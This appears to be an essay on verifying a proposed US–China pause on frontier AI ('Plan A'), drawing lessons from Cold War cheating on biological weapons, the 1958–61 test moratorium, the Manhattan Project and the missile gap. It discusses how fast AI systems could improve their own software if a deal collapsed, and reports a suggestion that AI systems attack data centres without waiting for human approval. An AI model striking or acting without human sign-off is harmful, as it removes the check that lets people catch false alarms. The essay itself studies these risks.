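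Plan A also brings China nearly level with America, because companies must publish their algorithms and China gets a larger share of the world's chips. Gan's version for equal rivals therefore fits it better than the main example. If a cheater would initially need 12 months to gain a decisive head start, slower compute growth means the agreement can be supported until about month 31 instead of month 12.4. For the agreement to last all 60 months, monitoring would have to cost about 40 percent less than Gan assumes, or about 92 percent less if compute grew at Gan's rate. Plan A's pause is therefore not hopeless on this test, but it depends on slowing compute growth.

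Forethought, a research group, fears that the window could be far shorter. It estimates that compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while the deal holds back the software that could best use it. If the deal collapsed, AI systems could use all this compute to improve their own software. Forethought cites an AI Futures Project estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes such a burst of progress about five times as fast. A burst that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

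The estimate of five times is uncertain, but a lower one would still leave little time to respond. If research speed grew only with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, the same burst would take less than four days in 2040. The risk depends more on whether AI systems could keep improving rapidly through software alone. Forethought accepts that without the stockpile built up under Plan A, a shortage of compute might prevent this, in which case the stockpile would create a new danger.

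Hidden chips seem less of a threat than a government turning its own declared data centres against the deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, reports that the AI Futures Project expects to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. If a government misused its declared data centres, inspectors might notice almost at once but could have only days to get an answer.

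Forethought suggests countries could stop adding compute and let software improve slowly. In Gan's model this would stop the window from shrinking, since a cheat at month 24 would have no more compute than one at month 0. But secret projects can get hold of leaked software more easily than data centres. Forethought also thinks AI improved by adding compute is probably easier to make safe, because developers can keep its reasoning in readable text. It still leans towards letting software improve first, partly because a country can add chips later but will be very reluctant to destroy those it has.

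### Restarts, sanctions and sabotage

A leader can respond faster if it prepares to restart before it needs to. It could keep its research staff together on safety work, reserve enough chips for training and agree beforehand who may order a restart and on what evidence. In Gan's example, cutting the restart delay from two months to nothing adds eight months to the agreement. Under Plan A, some compute stays in what Forethought calls "cold storage", out of the other country's reach, so that each side has a reserve if the deal fails.

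The same preparations make cheating easier, because a country with researchers, chips and plans ready for a quick restart is also ready for a quick breakout. Its rival cannot tell which it intends, so the security dilemma arises again. Inspectors could watch the reserve closely, and the agreement could require each side to announce any use of it, but both sides would then depend even more on quick detection.

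Sanctions are slower. Iklé expected them to work better on cautious cheats than on adventurous ones, and thought they would be hard for governments to sustain. Roberts is somewhat more hopeful because governments have learned to aim sanctions at particular companies and to impose them together. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for America in the North Korean nuclear crisis of the early 1990s, credited sanctions with helping to bring about the decisions Washington wanted. But countries often have little interest in punishing violations that don't threaten them. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern states did little about North Korea's violations, and East Asian states did little about Iraq's.

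The obvious sanction for breaking an AI agreement would be to cut off the supply of chips, but a cheat would keep the chips it already had, which might be all it needed. In Gan's model, even a measure that cut the follower's own research speed by a quarter from the first day would only lengthen its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Sanctions might therefore help deter a government that cared about its trade, but they would probably come too late to stop one that had already decided to break out.

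Sabotage could work faster. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to disrupt the project, perhaps first with secret cyberattacks on its training runs and, in the extreme case, with attacks on its data centres. Hendrycks and his colleagues believe sabotage is relatively easy and that this threat already exists between the major powers. To keep the deterrence stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see what happens inside them.

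Sabotage delays the rival, so the restrained country doesn't have to restart before the rival catches up. Even a country that is far behind can use sabotage, but any country that does must still discover the project in time, know where the important computers are and be willing to risk war. Restarting one's own research because of a false alarm is a serious mistake, but bombing an honest country's data centres because of one might start a war between nuclear powers.

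Under Plan A, the deal would let America and China sabotage each other's data centres. America would put nearly all its data centres in a place such as Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips in each country's data centres would also stop working unless the other country kept sending them encrypted permission. If either side broke the agreement, the other could shut down or destroy its compute, and would expect the same in return.

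Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat. Fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from using their weapons, but under Plan A it would discourage the honest country from punishing the cheat. If America cheated, China could destroy America's data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. If both countries' data centres were destroyed, the reserves in cold storage would give America about ten times as much compute as China, up from less than twice as much under the deal. America might also copy its new models and algorithms elsewhere before the attack. To carry out the threat, China would have to believe that a fast race was dangerous enough to justify wrecking its own economy to stop it.

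*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects instead that Plan A has no agreed procedure for deciding what counts as a violation, so the two presidents must bargain and threaten until one gives way. It adds that either country might destroy the other's compute for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for example if it thought its own economy depended less on chips. A member of the Plan A team replied that the team had debated how much structure to add and that even a loosely organised deal would be better than the present situation. That may be true of the deal as a whole, but it doesn't speed up a decision that may have to be made within days.

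Forethought tentatively suggests letting highly reliable AI systems attack the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable and cut decision time to almost nothing, but it would also remove the step at which people could catch a false alarm.

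## What happened when a state held back and its rival secretly did not?

Twice during the Cold War, the United States held back while the Soviet Union secretly did not. After the United States closed its biological weapons programme in 1969, the Soviet Union built the largest one in history. While neither country was testing nuclear weapons between 1958 and 1961, the Soviet Union prepared a huge series of tests. The United States lost little either time, but partly for reasons that don't apply to AI.

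### The Soviet biological weapons programme

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that America destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted its facilities to other work. Britain, which had also given up biological weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The British draft covered research and provided for inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions from the final text. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975, therefore relied on its members to comply without inspections.

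At the end of 1971, months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Its scientists genetically engineered bacteria that could resist antibiotics and viruses that could get past vaccines. The whole programme had 40 to 50 facilities. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, puts its staff at 65,000. At least seven or eight factories were ready to start making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

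The United States unintentionally helped the Soviet programme. Leitenberg found that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already discernible in the old American programme. Soviet engineers apparently also copied small germ bombs from technical details that the Pentagon had published in 1962 and 1972. The Soviets could therefore keep learning from past American work after Nixon's decision ended it.

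### Twenty years to an admission

In April 1979, workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk took a clogged filter out of an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours without it, and anthrax spores drifted over the neighbourhood. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Soviet reports counted 96 cases and 66 deaths. The true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

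American agencies already had satellite images from that spring showing roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant. But according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), they looked at the images closely only after a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported an accident that October. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* shows that by March 1980 most of the agencies had concluded that the Soviets very probably still had an active weapons programme there. The State Department accepted that the accident had involved weapons stocks, but not that the plant was still producing them.

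The Soviet government blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat, and some American scientists thought that might be true. The CIA had asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime opponent of biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He doubted the intelligence agencies' sources, and in 1988 he called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible". The agencies had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, but later investigations, some involving Meselson, did not support the charge. That false alarm probably made people less willing to believe the accurate charge about Sverdlovsk. Meselson's team could not visit the city until 1992 and 1993, when it found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. In 1994 he published his conclusion that the anthrax had come from the plant, but he left open the possibility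 that the work there had been defensive.

Defectors revealed the size of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main research institutes, fled to Britain in 1989, in October according to Leitenberg but in March according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected in 1992. In *Biohazard*, he claims to have given American officials their first comprehensive picture of its work. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, dates the full revelation to the two defections. Not all of Alibek's account has held up. At a talk described by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg rejected Alibek's claim that the Soviets had put biological weapons on long-range missiles.

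How long detection took depends on whom the evidence had to convince.

| Who accepted that a secret programme existed | When | Years after the expansion began |
|---|---|---|
| Most American intelligence agencies | March 1980 | 8 |
| American and British leaders, firmly enough to protest jointly | March 1990 | 18 |
| The Russian president, in public | May 1992 | 20 |

America and Britain responded to the secret Soviet biological weapons programme with protests. Leitenberg counts as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991 when their leaders and officials pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, or his foreign minister. Gorbachev kept denying the programme existed, although Politburo documents prove he knew about it. Meanwhile, the Soviet leadership debated the cover-up in private, according to History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010).

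In the talk that Wellerstein attended, Leitenberg criticised President George H. W. Bush for avoiding a confrontation with Gorbachev. Iklé had warned of this kind of hesitation in 1960. Washington also needed Gorbachev to agree to German reunification in 1990.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and promised to end it. That September, Russia agreed to let Western visitors into its military laboratories, but its negotiators drew out the talks until they broke down in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, so nobody outside Russia can be sure that the programme ever ended.

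### Why such a large violation changed so little

The Soviet biological weapons programme gave the country little advantage over the United States, mainly because both had nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, quote British analysts who thought biological weapons had a "negligible additional deterrent effect" beyond that of the hydrogen bomb. The United States could threaten to destroy the Soviet Union without them. Zilinskas reports that some Soviet defence officials saw no need for biological weapons once their nuclear arsenal was growing.

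The Soviets also had trouble delivering the weapons. Leitenberg found that they had sprays and small bombs for aircraft that could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, and he found no evidence of a germ warhead for intercontinental missiles. A commenter on Wellerstein's post objected that Soviet strategic bombers might have got through after nuclear missiles had wrecked American air defences. If so, the weapons would have mattered only in a war that had already destroyed much of both countries.

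Secrecy also limited the Soviet Union's gain. Zilinskas points out that hiding the weapons improved the chance of surprising an enemy but sacrificed their value as a deterrent. The Soviet Union could not threaten anyone with them in a crisis without admitting that it had broken the treaty.

American restraint might have looked much worse in a major war. Zilinskas describes scenarios in which Soviet forces would have spread smallpox or plague among the survivors of a nuclear exchange, or sickened the defenders of ports and airfields. Europe and China were within range, and NATO countries were poorly prepared. An American stock of germs would not have protected anyone from Soviet ones, though vaccines and detectors might have, and the convention allows defensive research. NATO's greater weakness was that it did not know which diseases to prepare for, so the long delay in detecting the Soviet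 program probably did more harm than the decision to stop making the weapons.

### Did Soviet officials believe that America had stopped?

Many people in the Soviet programme probably believed they were answering an American one. Scientists who had worked there told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that at compulsory briefings, KGB officers said America was still developing biological weapons. Some found the briefings crude, but others may well have believed them. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited a former American weapons building that was about to become a cancer laboratory. Boris Petrovsky, the health minister, complained afterwards that the visit had been superficial. A simpler explanation for the suspicion, given in Wellerstein's notes, is that Soviet officials assumed Americans would cheat because they would have done so themselves.

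American agencies had encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviets false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they kept using a double agent to claim that America was secretly continuing its programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as saying that the false reports may have led the Soviets to expand their anthrax programme massively. In 2014, however, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true if the deception led the Soviets to produce more anthrax but was not the reason for the programme as a whole.

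Soviet leaders probably knew that America had stopped. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have had evidence of this, and Leitenberg notes that their agents never found a site for the supposed American work. But some influential people had their own reasons to want a programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to rebuild Soviet genetics, which the state had suppressed for decades. He reportedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon. Better proof of American restraint would have weakened the argument for the programme, but it probably would not have persuaded people who wanted one for other reasons.

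### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

President Dwight Eisenhower suspended American nuclear tests for a year from 31 October 1958, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would stop too, and later extended the pause through 1959. In December 1959 he announced that America was free to test again, but promised to give notice first. A few days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, pledged not to test unless Western countries did. From then on, the moratorium rested on these two public statements, without a treaty or inspectors.

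America stopped testing at a convenient time, the day after the last test in its 1958 series, Hardtack, on 30 October. In a 1958 report since published by the State Department, a government working group had advised against stopping before Hardtack ended. It expected that America would by then have tested warhead designs in every weight class from 100 to 20,000 pounds. Some officials still wanted to test small battlefield weapons, and Burr and Montford (2003) describe the pressure on both Eisenhower and his successor, John F. Kennedy, to resume testing for that purpose.

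On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first bomb of the new series two days later. The White House complained that the Soviets had acted without warning but after a great deal of preparation. The United States learned of the tests at once but apparently missed the preparation. By the end of October, the Soviets had set off two bombs with estimated yields equivalent to 30 million and 50 million tons of TNT.

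An American intelligence estimate from that September, *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), suggests that Soviet leaders had expected America to resume testing first and take the blame. When it had not done so by July or August, they had to decide whether to go ahead alone. The estimate also links the timing to the West's firm stand in the crisis over Berlin. The Soviet expectation had some basis. On 8 August, Kennedy's national security adviser had requested a standby plan for new tests, according to the State Department's *August 1961*, a list of government documents.

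Kennedy ordered testing to resume on 5 September, and the first American test took place underground in Nevada ten days later. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, tests could start quickly at the Nevada site but were kept small because of fears of fallout. Larger tests in the atmosphere began only in late April 1962, nearly eight months after the first Soviet explosion.

America could have been better prepared. On the day of Kennedy's order, officials were still working out what cable they needed to buy, although they had discussed the same needs in July and August. But incomplete preparation explains only part of the delay. In late October, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers thought a useful atmospheric test was possible before the end of the month if the president decided within a few days. One test would not have matched the Soviet series, but the advice suggests that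 Kennedy waited partly for political reasons.

The Soviets gained several months in which they could learn from very large explosions while America could not. America gained politically, and Murrow told Kennedy in *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency (Murrow)* that the world's press was critical of the Soviet decision. The White House (1961) called the announcement "atomic blackmail" and expressed confidence in the size of the American stockpile. It had a motive to sound confident, but a few months of Soviet tests could hardly offset a large arsenal of proven weapons. Neither country had tested for about 34 months before the Soviets resumed, so America fell behind only between the Soviet restart and its own.

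### Tests too small to detect

The 1958 working group thought a good international detection system would prevent the Soviet Union from improving its weapons much by secret testing, except at small yields. The exception mattered because many American officials wanted to test small weapons. A rival that kept its explosions small enough might have developed such weapons while appearing to hold back.

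What counts as a test can also be unclear. On 7 August 1961, during the moratorium, Kennedy approved raising a limit on laboratory experiments to one ton, apparently the explosive force of a ton of TNT. A Soviet official who learned of this might have called it cheating.

In 2026 the United States accused China of secret low-yield tests, which China denied. The dispute is hard to settle from outside because a very small explosion may leave little or no clear evidence. A small test is also easier to overreact to than a large one. If the accusation is true, China may learn something about small weapons or how its existing ones work, but it can't secretly test a large new bomb at full power. If the accusation is false and the United States resumes testing in response, it will have ended a moratorium that China was keeping.

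### Substitutes, gains and readiness

America could stop making biological weapons because it had nuclear ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this is typical. They know of no clear case in which great powers agreed not to develop an important weapon without having another that could serve the same purpose, and their list of arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century includes none.

They also consider two treaties that might seem to be exceptions. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, but these weapons did not seem very useful at the time, and countries could still develop them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that would not have worked well enough to change the strategic balance. When missile defence began to look practical, the United States withdrew.

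The test moratorium comes closer to being a counterexample, since no other weapon could replace the hydrogen bomb. But it stopped only testing, so both sides could keep building bombs from designs they had already tested, and the bombs they had were a substitute for new ones. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 fits the claim even better, because it banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground.

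The claim is therefore consistent with both cases, but it is less informative than it sounds, because almost any weapon that states have given up can look replaceable or unimportant afterwards. More importantly, the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons to fall back on, and it built a vast biological programme anyway. Having a substitute makes it easier for a state to stop, but it doesn't ensure that its rival will stop too.

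How much slow detection mattered depended on how much the rival could gain. American agencies took eight years to conclude that the Soviet Union was probably cheating. That delay was tolerable because no stockpile of anthrax would have let Moscow dictate terms to a nuclear power. In AI, the same delay would be eight times the 12 months that Gan's follower needs to catch up with a leader that has halted.

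Readiness mattered more in the test moratorium. America kept enough of its weapons establishment going to test again within two weeks, but it took almost eight months to respond on a similar scale. An AI developer might face the same gap, because it could return its chips to training within days or weeks but would then need perhaps three months to train a new model. Its first visible response would come well before the rival lost its advantage.

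### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI has no obvious substitute. A country that fell behind in AI would still have its nuclear weapons, which might protect it from the worst consequences, but only as long as its rival could not use AI to make them ineffective. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a RAND workshop whose participants thought even near-term AI might undermine nuclear stability between countries such as the United States and China. Nuclear weapons would not replace the economic benefits of AI. A company that fell behind would have no comparable protection.

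Unlike stored biological weapons, a secret AI system can also be useful in peacetime. An unreleased model can write code, help to design its successor or break into other countries' computers. A covert programme could therefore strengthen the country running it, and speed up its own progress, without outsiders knowing it existed.

A covert AI programme might also go undetected. Training a model causes no explosion, whereas an atmospheric nuclear test is impossible to miss. An accident inside a data centre might leave no evidence visible to outsiders, whereas the Sverdlovsk accident killed dozens of people in a large city. The Soviet programme had about 65,000 staff, yet 18 years passed between its expansion and Pasechnik's defection. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a covert AI programme could draw on only hundreds to thousands of people, so it would have far fewer potential defectors.

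Cheating is in one respect easier to detect in AI than in biological weapons, because frontier training needs specialised chips, which inspectors could count if they had access. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and the Soviets hid their weapons laboratories among ordinary institutes. But Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that great powers have never accepted such intrusive monitoring of their own military technology. The Biological Weapons Convention's negotiators could leave out inspections because governments did not consider a violation a critical threat to their security. Governments that expect AI to decide the balance of power have much more reason to demand inspections, but also more reason to refuse them.

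## What were hidden rivals doing when states raced out of fear of them?

The United States started its full-scale atomic bomb project in 1942 because it feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Germany had given up two months earlier, but American officials took more than two years to find out. Racing against a rival that has stopped is the opposite mistake from holding back while a rival cheats. American intelligence has both overestimated and underestimated rivals' nuclear programs, sometimes within a few years of each other, and its record is a useful guide to present fears about China.

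### The German bomb

A German team discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that German research on it had begun. America reacted slowly. The government had spent only about $300,000 on fission research by November 1941, according to *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence (Houghton 2013). By 1942 American scientists feared that Germany was well ahead, largely because they admired German physics. They knew very little about the German project itself.

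In June 1942 the German scientists decided that separating uranium isotopes was too difficult in wartime, and turned to reactors for powering ships. Hitler, who knew nothing of the American and British programmes, invested in rockets. The director of the German project later estimated that it had spent about 5 million marks during the war, compared with 200 or 300 million for rockets. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942. In 1944 it consumed 0.4 percent of America's economic output, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022).

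British scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), but the Americans did not accept what little the British told them. American officials were convinced only by Alsos, a mission of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies in search of German research. Twenty-nine months after the German decision, on 25 November 1944, Alsos entered Strasbourg and found several physicists disguised as medical staff in a hospital. The physicists said little, but their papers showed that Germany had not separated a useful amount of bomb-grade uranium and had barely begun work on a reactor. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, thought the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940. He later called the evidence "irrefutable", according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes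 French government arsenal, September 1944*.

Officials still wanted to be sure, so in December 1944 they sent an agent, Moe Berg, to hear the physicist Werner Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to kill Heisenberg if he became convinced that Germany was close to a bomb. The lecture had nothing to do with bombs, and Berg, who knew only basic physics, couldn't follow it. He later talked with Heisenberg while walking him home from a dinner party, and decided that there was no danger.

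The finding did not stop the Manhattan Project or even Alsos, although Goudsmit wrote to his wife that he might be home around Christmas. The government gave Alsos more people and assigned it to keep German uranium and scientists out of Soviet hands. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* describes how the Manhattan Project's purpose gradually changed from deterring Germany to attacking Japan.

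One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, did leave. In the *Rotblat Account*, he recalls General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, remarking in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat writes that colleagues who had joined because of Germany stayed most often to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that the usual story of Rotblat leaving purely out of conviction is too simple. But Rotblat's explanation of why the others stayed is plausible, and it suggests that learning the truth about a rival does little good once a project has acquired other purposes.

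The Bulletin argues that the scientists were right to call for a sprint in 1942, given how little they knew. That seems fair, since a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so bad that even a small chance of it could justify racing. But America made the avoidable mistake of having no organised effort to investigate the German project until 1943, when the government put Groves in charge of atomic intelligence. The Bulletin adds that the sprint helped the Soviet Union, which could not otherwise have stolen American secrets and built its own bomb so quickly.

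### The Soviet bomb and the hydrogen bomb

American agencies thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Many of the same people had worked on the estimates for Germany and the Soviet Union, and Houghton attributes the difference between the two mainly to how Americans viewed each country's science and how they organised their intelligence work. They respected and feared German science, so they built a strong central organisation to study it, then let that organisation fall apart after the war because they thought Soviet science was inferior. Analysts had hardly any information from inside the Soviet Union, so they guessed from how long the work had taken in America and Germany.

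Many Americans still had a low opinion of Soviet science after the test. Commentators suggested that the Soviets had used slave labour, skipped safety measures or relied on captured German scientists, though the Germans had never come close to a bomb. American intelligence remained weak, and the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, surprised the agencies again in 1957.

The 1949 test led to an argument over whether America should build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. On 30 October the General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, recommended against it. The majority wanted an unqualified promise not to develop the weapon. They argued that building it would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and that America could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with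 its large stock of atomic ones. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the promise to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed inviting all countries to join a pledge, and thought America could probably detect a test by anyone who broke it, even without inspectors.

Supporters of the hydrogen bomb replied that the Soviets would eventually build one, and that if the United States did not, it would be deliberately choosing to become a second-class power. President Truman sided with them on 31 January 1950.

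The Americans who feared a Soviet hydrogen bomb were right that the Soviet Union was interested in one. A group that included the physicist Andrei Sakharov had been working on it since June 1948, but the Soviets were well behind. America tested a device with a yield of about 10 megatons (million tons of TNT) in November 1952. *Sakharov's turning point* (Wellerstein, 2014) reports that the Soviets did not test a bomb in the megaton range until November 1955, though theirs was already small enough to drop from an aircraft, unlike the American device.

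Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of America's two weapons laboratories, later argued that waiting to develop the hydrogen bomb would have put America at little disadvantage. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York (1975) wrote that America could have relied on its atomic bombs until the Soviets showed progress toward a hydrogen bomb, and still built its own at about the same time as they did.

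The dates roughly support York. America took 33 months to get from Truman's decision to its first full-scale test. If it had started only in August 1953, when the Soviets tested a smaller bomb that used some fusion, and had taken just as long, it would have succeeded in May 1956, six months after the Soviets. It would have had well over a thousand atomic bombs to protect it during those six months. This assumes that American scientists would have found a workable design as quickly as they did, which was partly luck.

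Sakharov doubted that American restraint would have influenced the Soviet Union. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project, would have taken an American decision to stop as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on to avoid a trap or to exploit American foolishness.

York and Sakharov could both be right, because they were answering different questions. If Sakharov was right, the majority's hope of setting an example was probably futile while Stalin lived. But York's argument holds even if the Soviets kept going, as long as the United States had early enough warning and a stock of weapons that would make a short delay tolerable. The American decision may also have sped up the Soviet program. A month after the 1952 test, Beria wrote to his officials about it and told them to make every effort to finish their own bomb.

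### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to America, and Khrushchev soon boasted of mass production. American agencies had few sources inside the country and disagreed about how many missiles it would deploy. The figures below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*; from Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection published by the CIA; and from the September 1961 estimate, the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*.

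| When the agencies made the estimate | Date it was for | Army and Navy | CIA | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | 1960 | not given | 100 | 500 |
| 1960 | Mid-1961 | about 50 | about 100 | about 200 |
| September 1961 | Mid to late 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 |

Day's *Of myths and missiles* confirms that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental ballistic missiles in 1961. America had about 40 and had never been behind. The Bulletin, following the former presidential adviser Daniel Ellsberg, says the September 1961 intelligence estimate counted exactly four Soviet missiles, but the estimate's text gives 10 to 25.

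The error arose partly because until 1960 the agencies estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build, and politicians and journalists compared this with how many America planned to build. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful but clumsy. The Soviets could have built many more, but their leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better model.

It was also hard to prove that the missiles did not exist, because finding none at one suspected site did not rule them out at others. In April 1960 a group of analysts from several agencies concluded that the only operational ICBM site was the test range at Tyuratam, but the official estimates stayed high for more than a year afterward. The first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable pictures than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel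 spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Even in September 1961, the agencies had good coverage of just over half of the areas most likely to have missiles, and the Air Force still would not accept the new estimate.

Americans had been right, however, that the Soviet Union was arming quickly, though wrong about which weapons it was building. The same estimate that found so few ICBMs counted 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of America's European allies. It projected 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963.

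America responded to the Soviet launches of 1957 by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. The Bulletin blames this rush for bringing forward the time when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The rush may have brought that time forward by a few years, but probably not more, since the Soviets were already developing a better missile.

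### Iraq, missed and then imagined

Iraq's nuclear programme shows that inspectors can miss a large secret effort in a country they visit regularly. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and reported nothing missing, while Iraq was building secret plants to enrich uranium. Some used calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines from the Manhattan Project. Few people were looking for them because America had long since abandoned them as inefficient. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned, found that American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing began. Inspectors later found more than 20.

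A decade later American agencies made the opposite mistake. In October 2002 most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and never restarted it. Analysts who remembered how much they had missed the first time were probably more willing to believe that Iraq was hiding something again.

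### Which way do estimates err?

American agencies also underestimated rivals, including the Soviet Union in 1949 and Iraq before 1991, but their errors were not random. When they had little evidence about a programme, they relied on their general opinion of its country, and overrated the country whose science they admired. A recent surprise also seems to have pushed the next estimate the other way, as when the missile gap followed the shocks of 1949 and Sputnik.

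Interests also mattered, most clearly in the missile gap, when several agencies interpreted roughly the same evidence. The Air Force, which would operate most of America's new missiles, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. John F. Kennedy used the Air Force's numbers in his presidential campaign, although officials had given him lower ones. The Arms Control Association cautions that nobody can be sure of the motives involved, but the estimates differed fourfold and matched each service's budget interests, which suggests those interests had some influence. Even the Army and Navy estimates were far too high, so discounting the Air Force's would not have been enough to correct the error.

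Rivals also try to mislead, sometimes by exaggerating their strength and sometimes by hiding it. Khrushchev wanted Americans to believe in missiles he did not have, because the belief protected him. A government that is breaking a promise, as the Soviets did with biological weapons, wants to look weaker than it is. A rival's boasts and its silence are therefore both poor evidence of what it has built.

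Analysts who want to protect their careers have some reason to overestimate a threat. Exaggerating it brings money to whoever is hired to counter it, and the public may never learn that the money was wasted. Underestimating it benefits the rival and, for a while, anyone who would rather spend the money on something else. But a test or a war usually exposes an underestimate, and the analysts who made it get blamed.

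### What is China trying to build?

American leaders now describe AI as a race with China, and Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect examples in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. The White House's AI Action Plan says America is racing for "global dominance", and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. The original Manhattan Project began just after Germany, the rival it was meant to beat, had given up on building a bomb.

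China's published plans are ambitious, but they are mostly about industry. The State Council's 2017 plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. OpenAI was probably referring to this plan when it warned the American government in 2025 of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Neither plan sets a target for superintelligence.

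Chinese companies are more direct about their aims. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI and that its main problem was access to chips, not money. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described AGI as only a step towards superintelligence. Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years, while Amazon alone expected to spend about $100 billion in 2025. Chinese companies also have far less compute than American ones.

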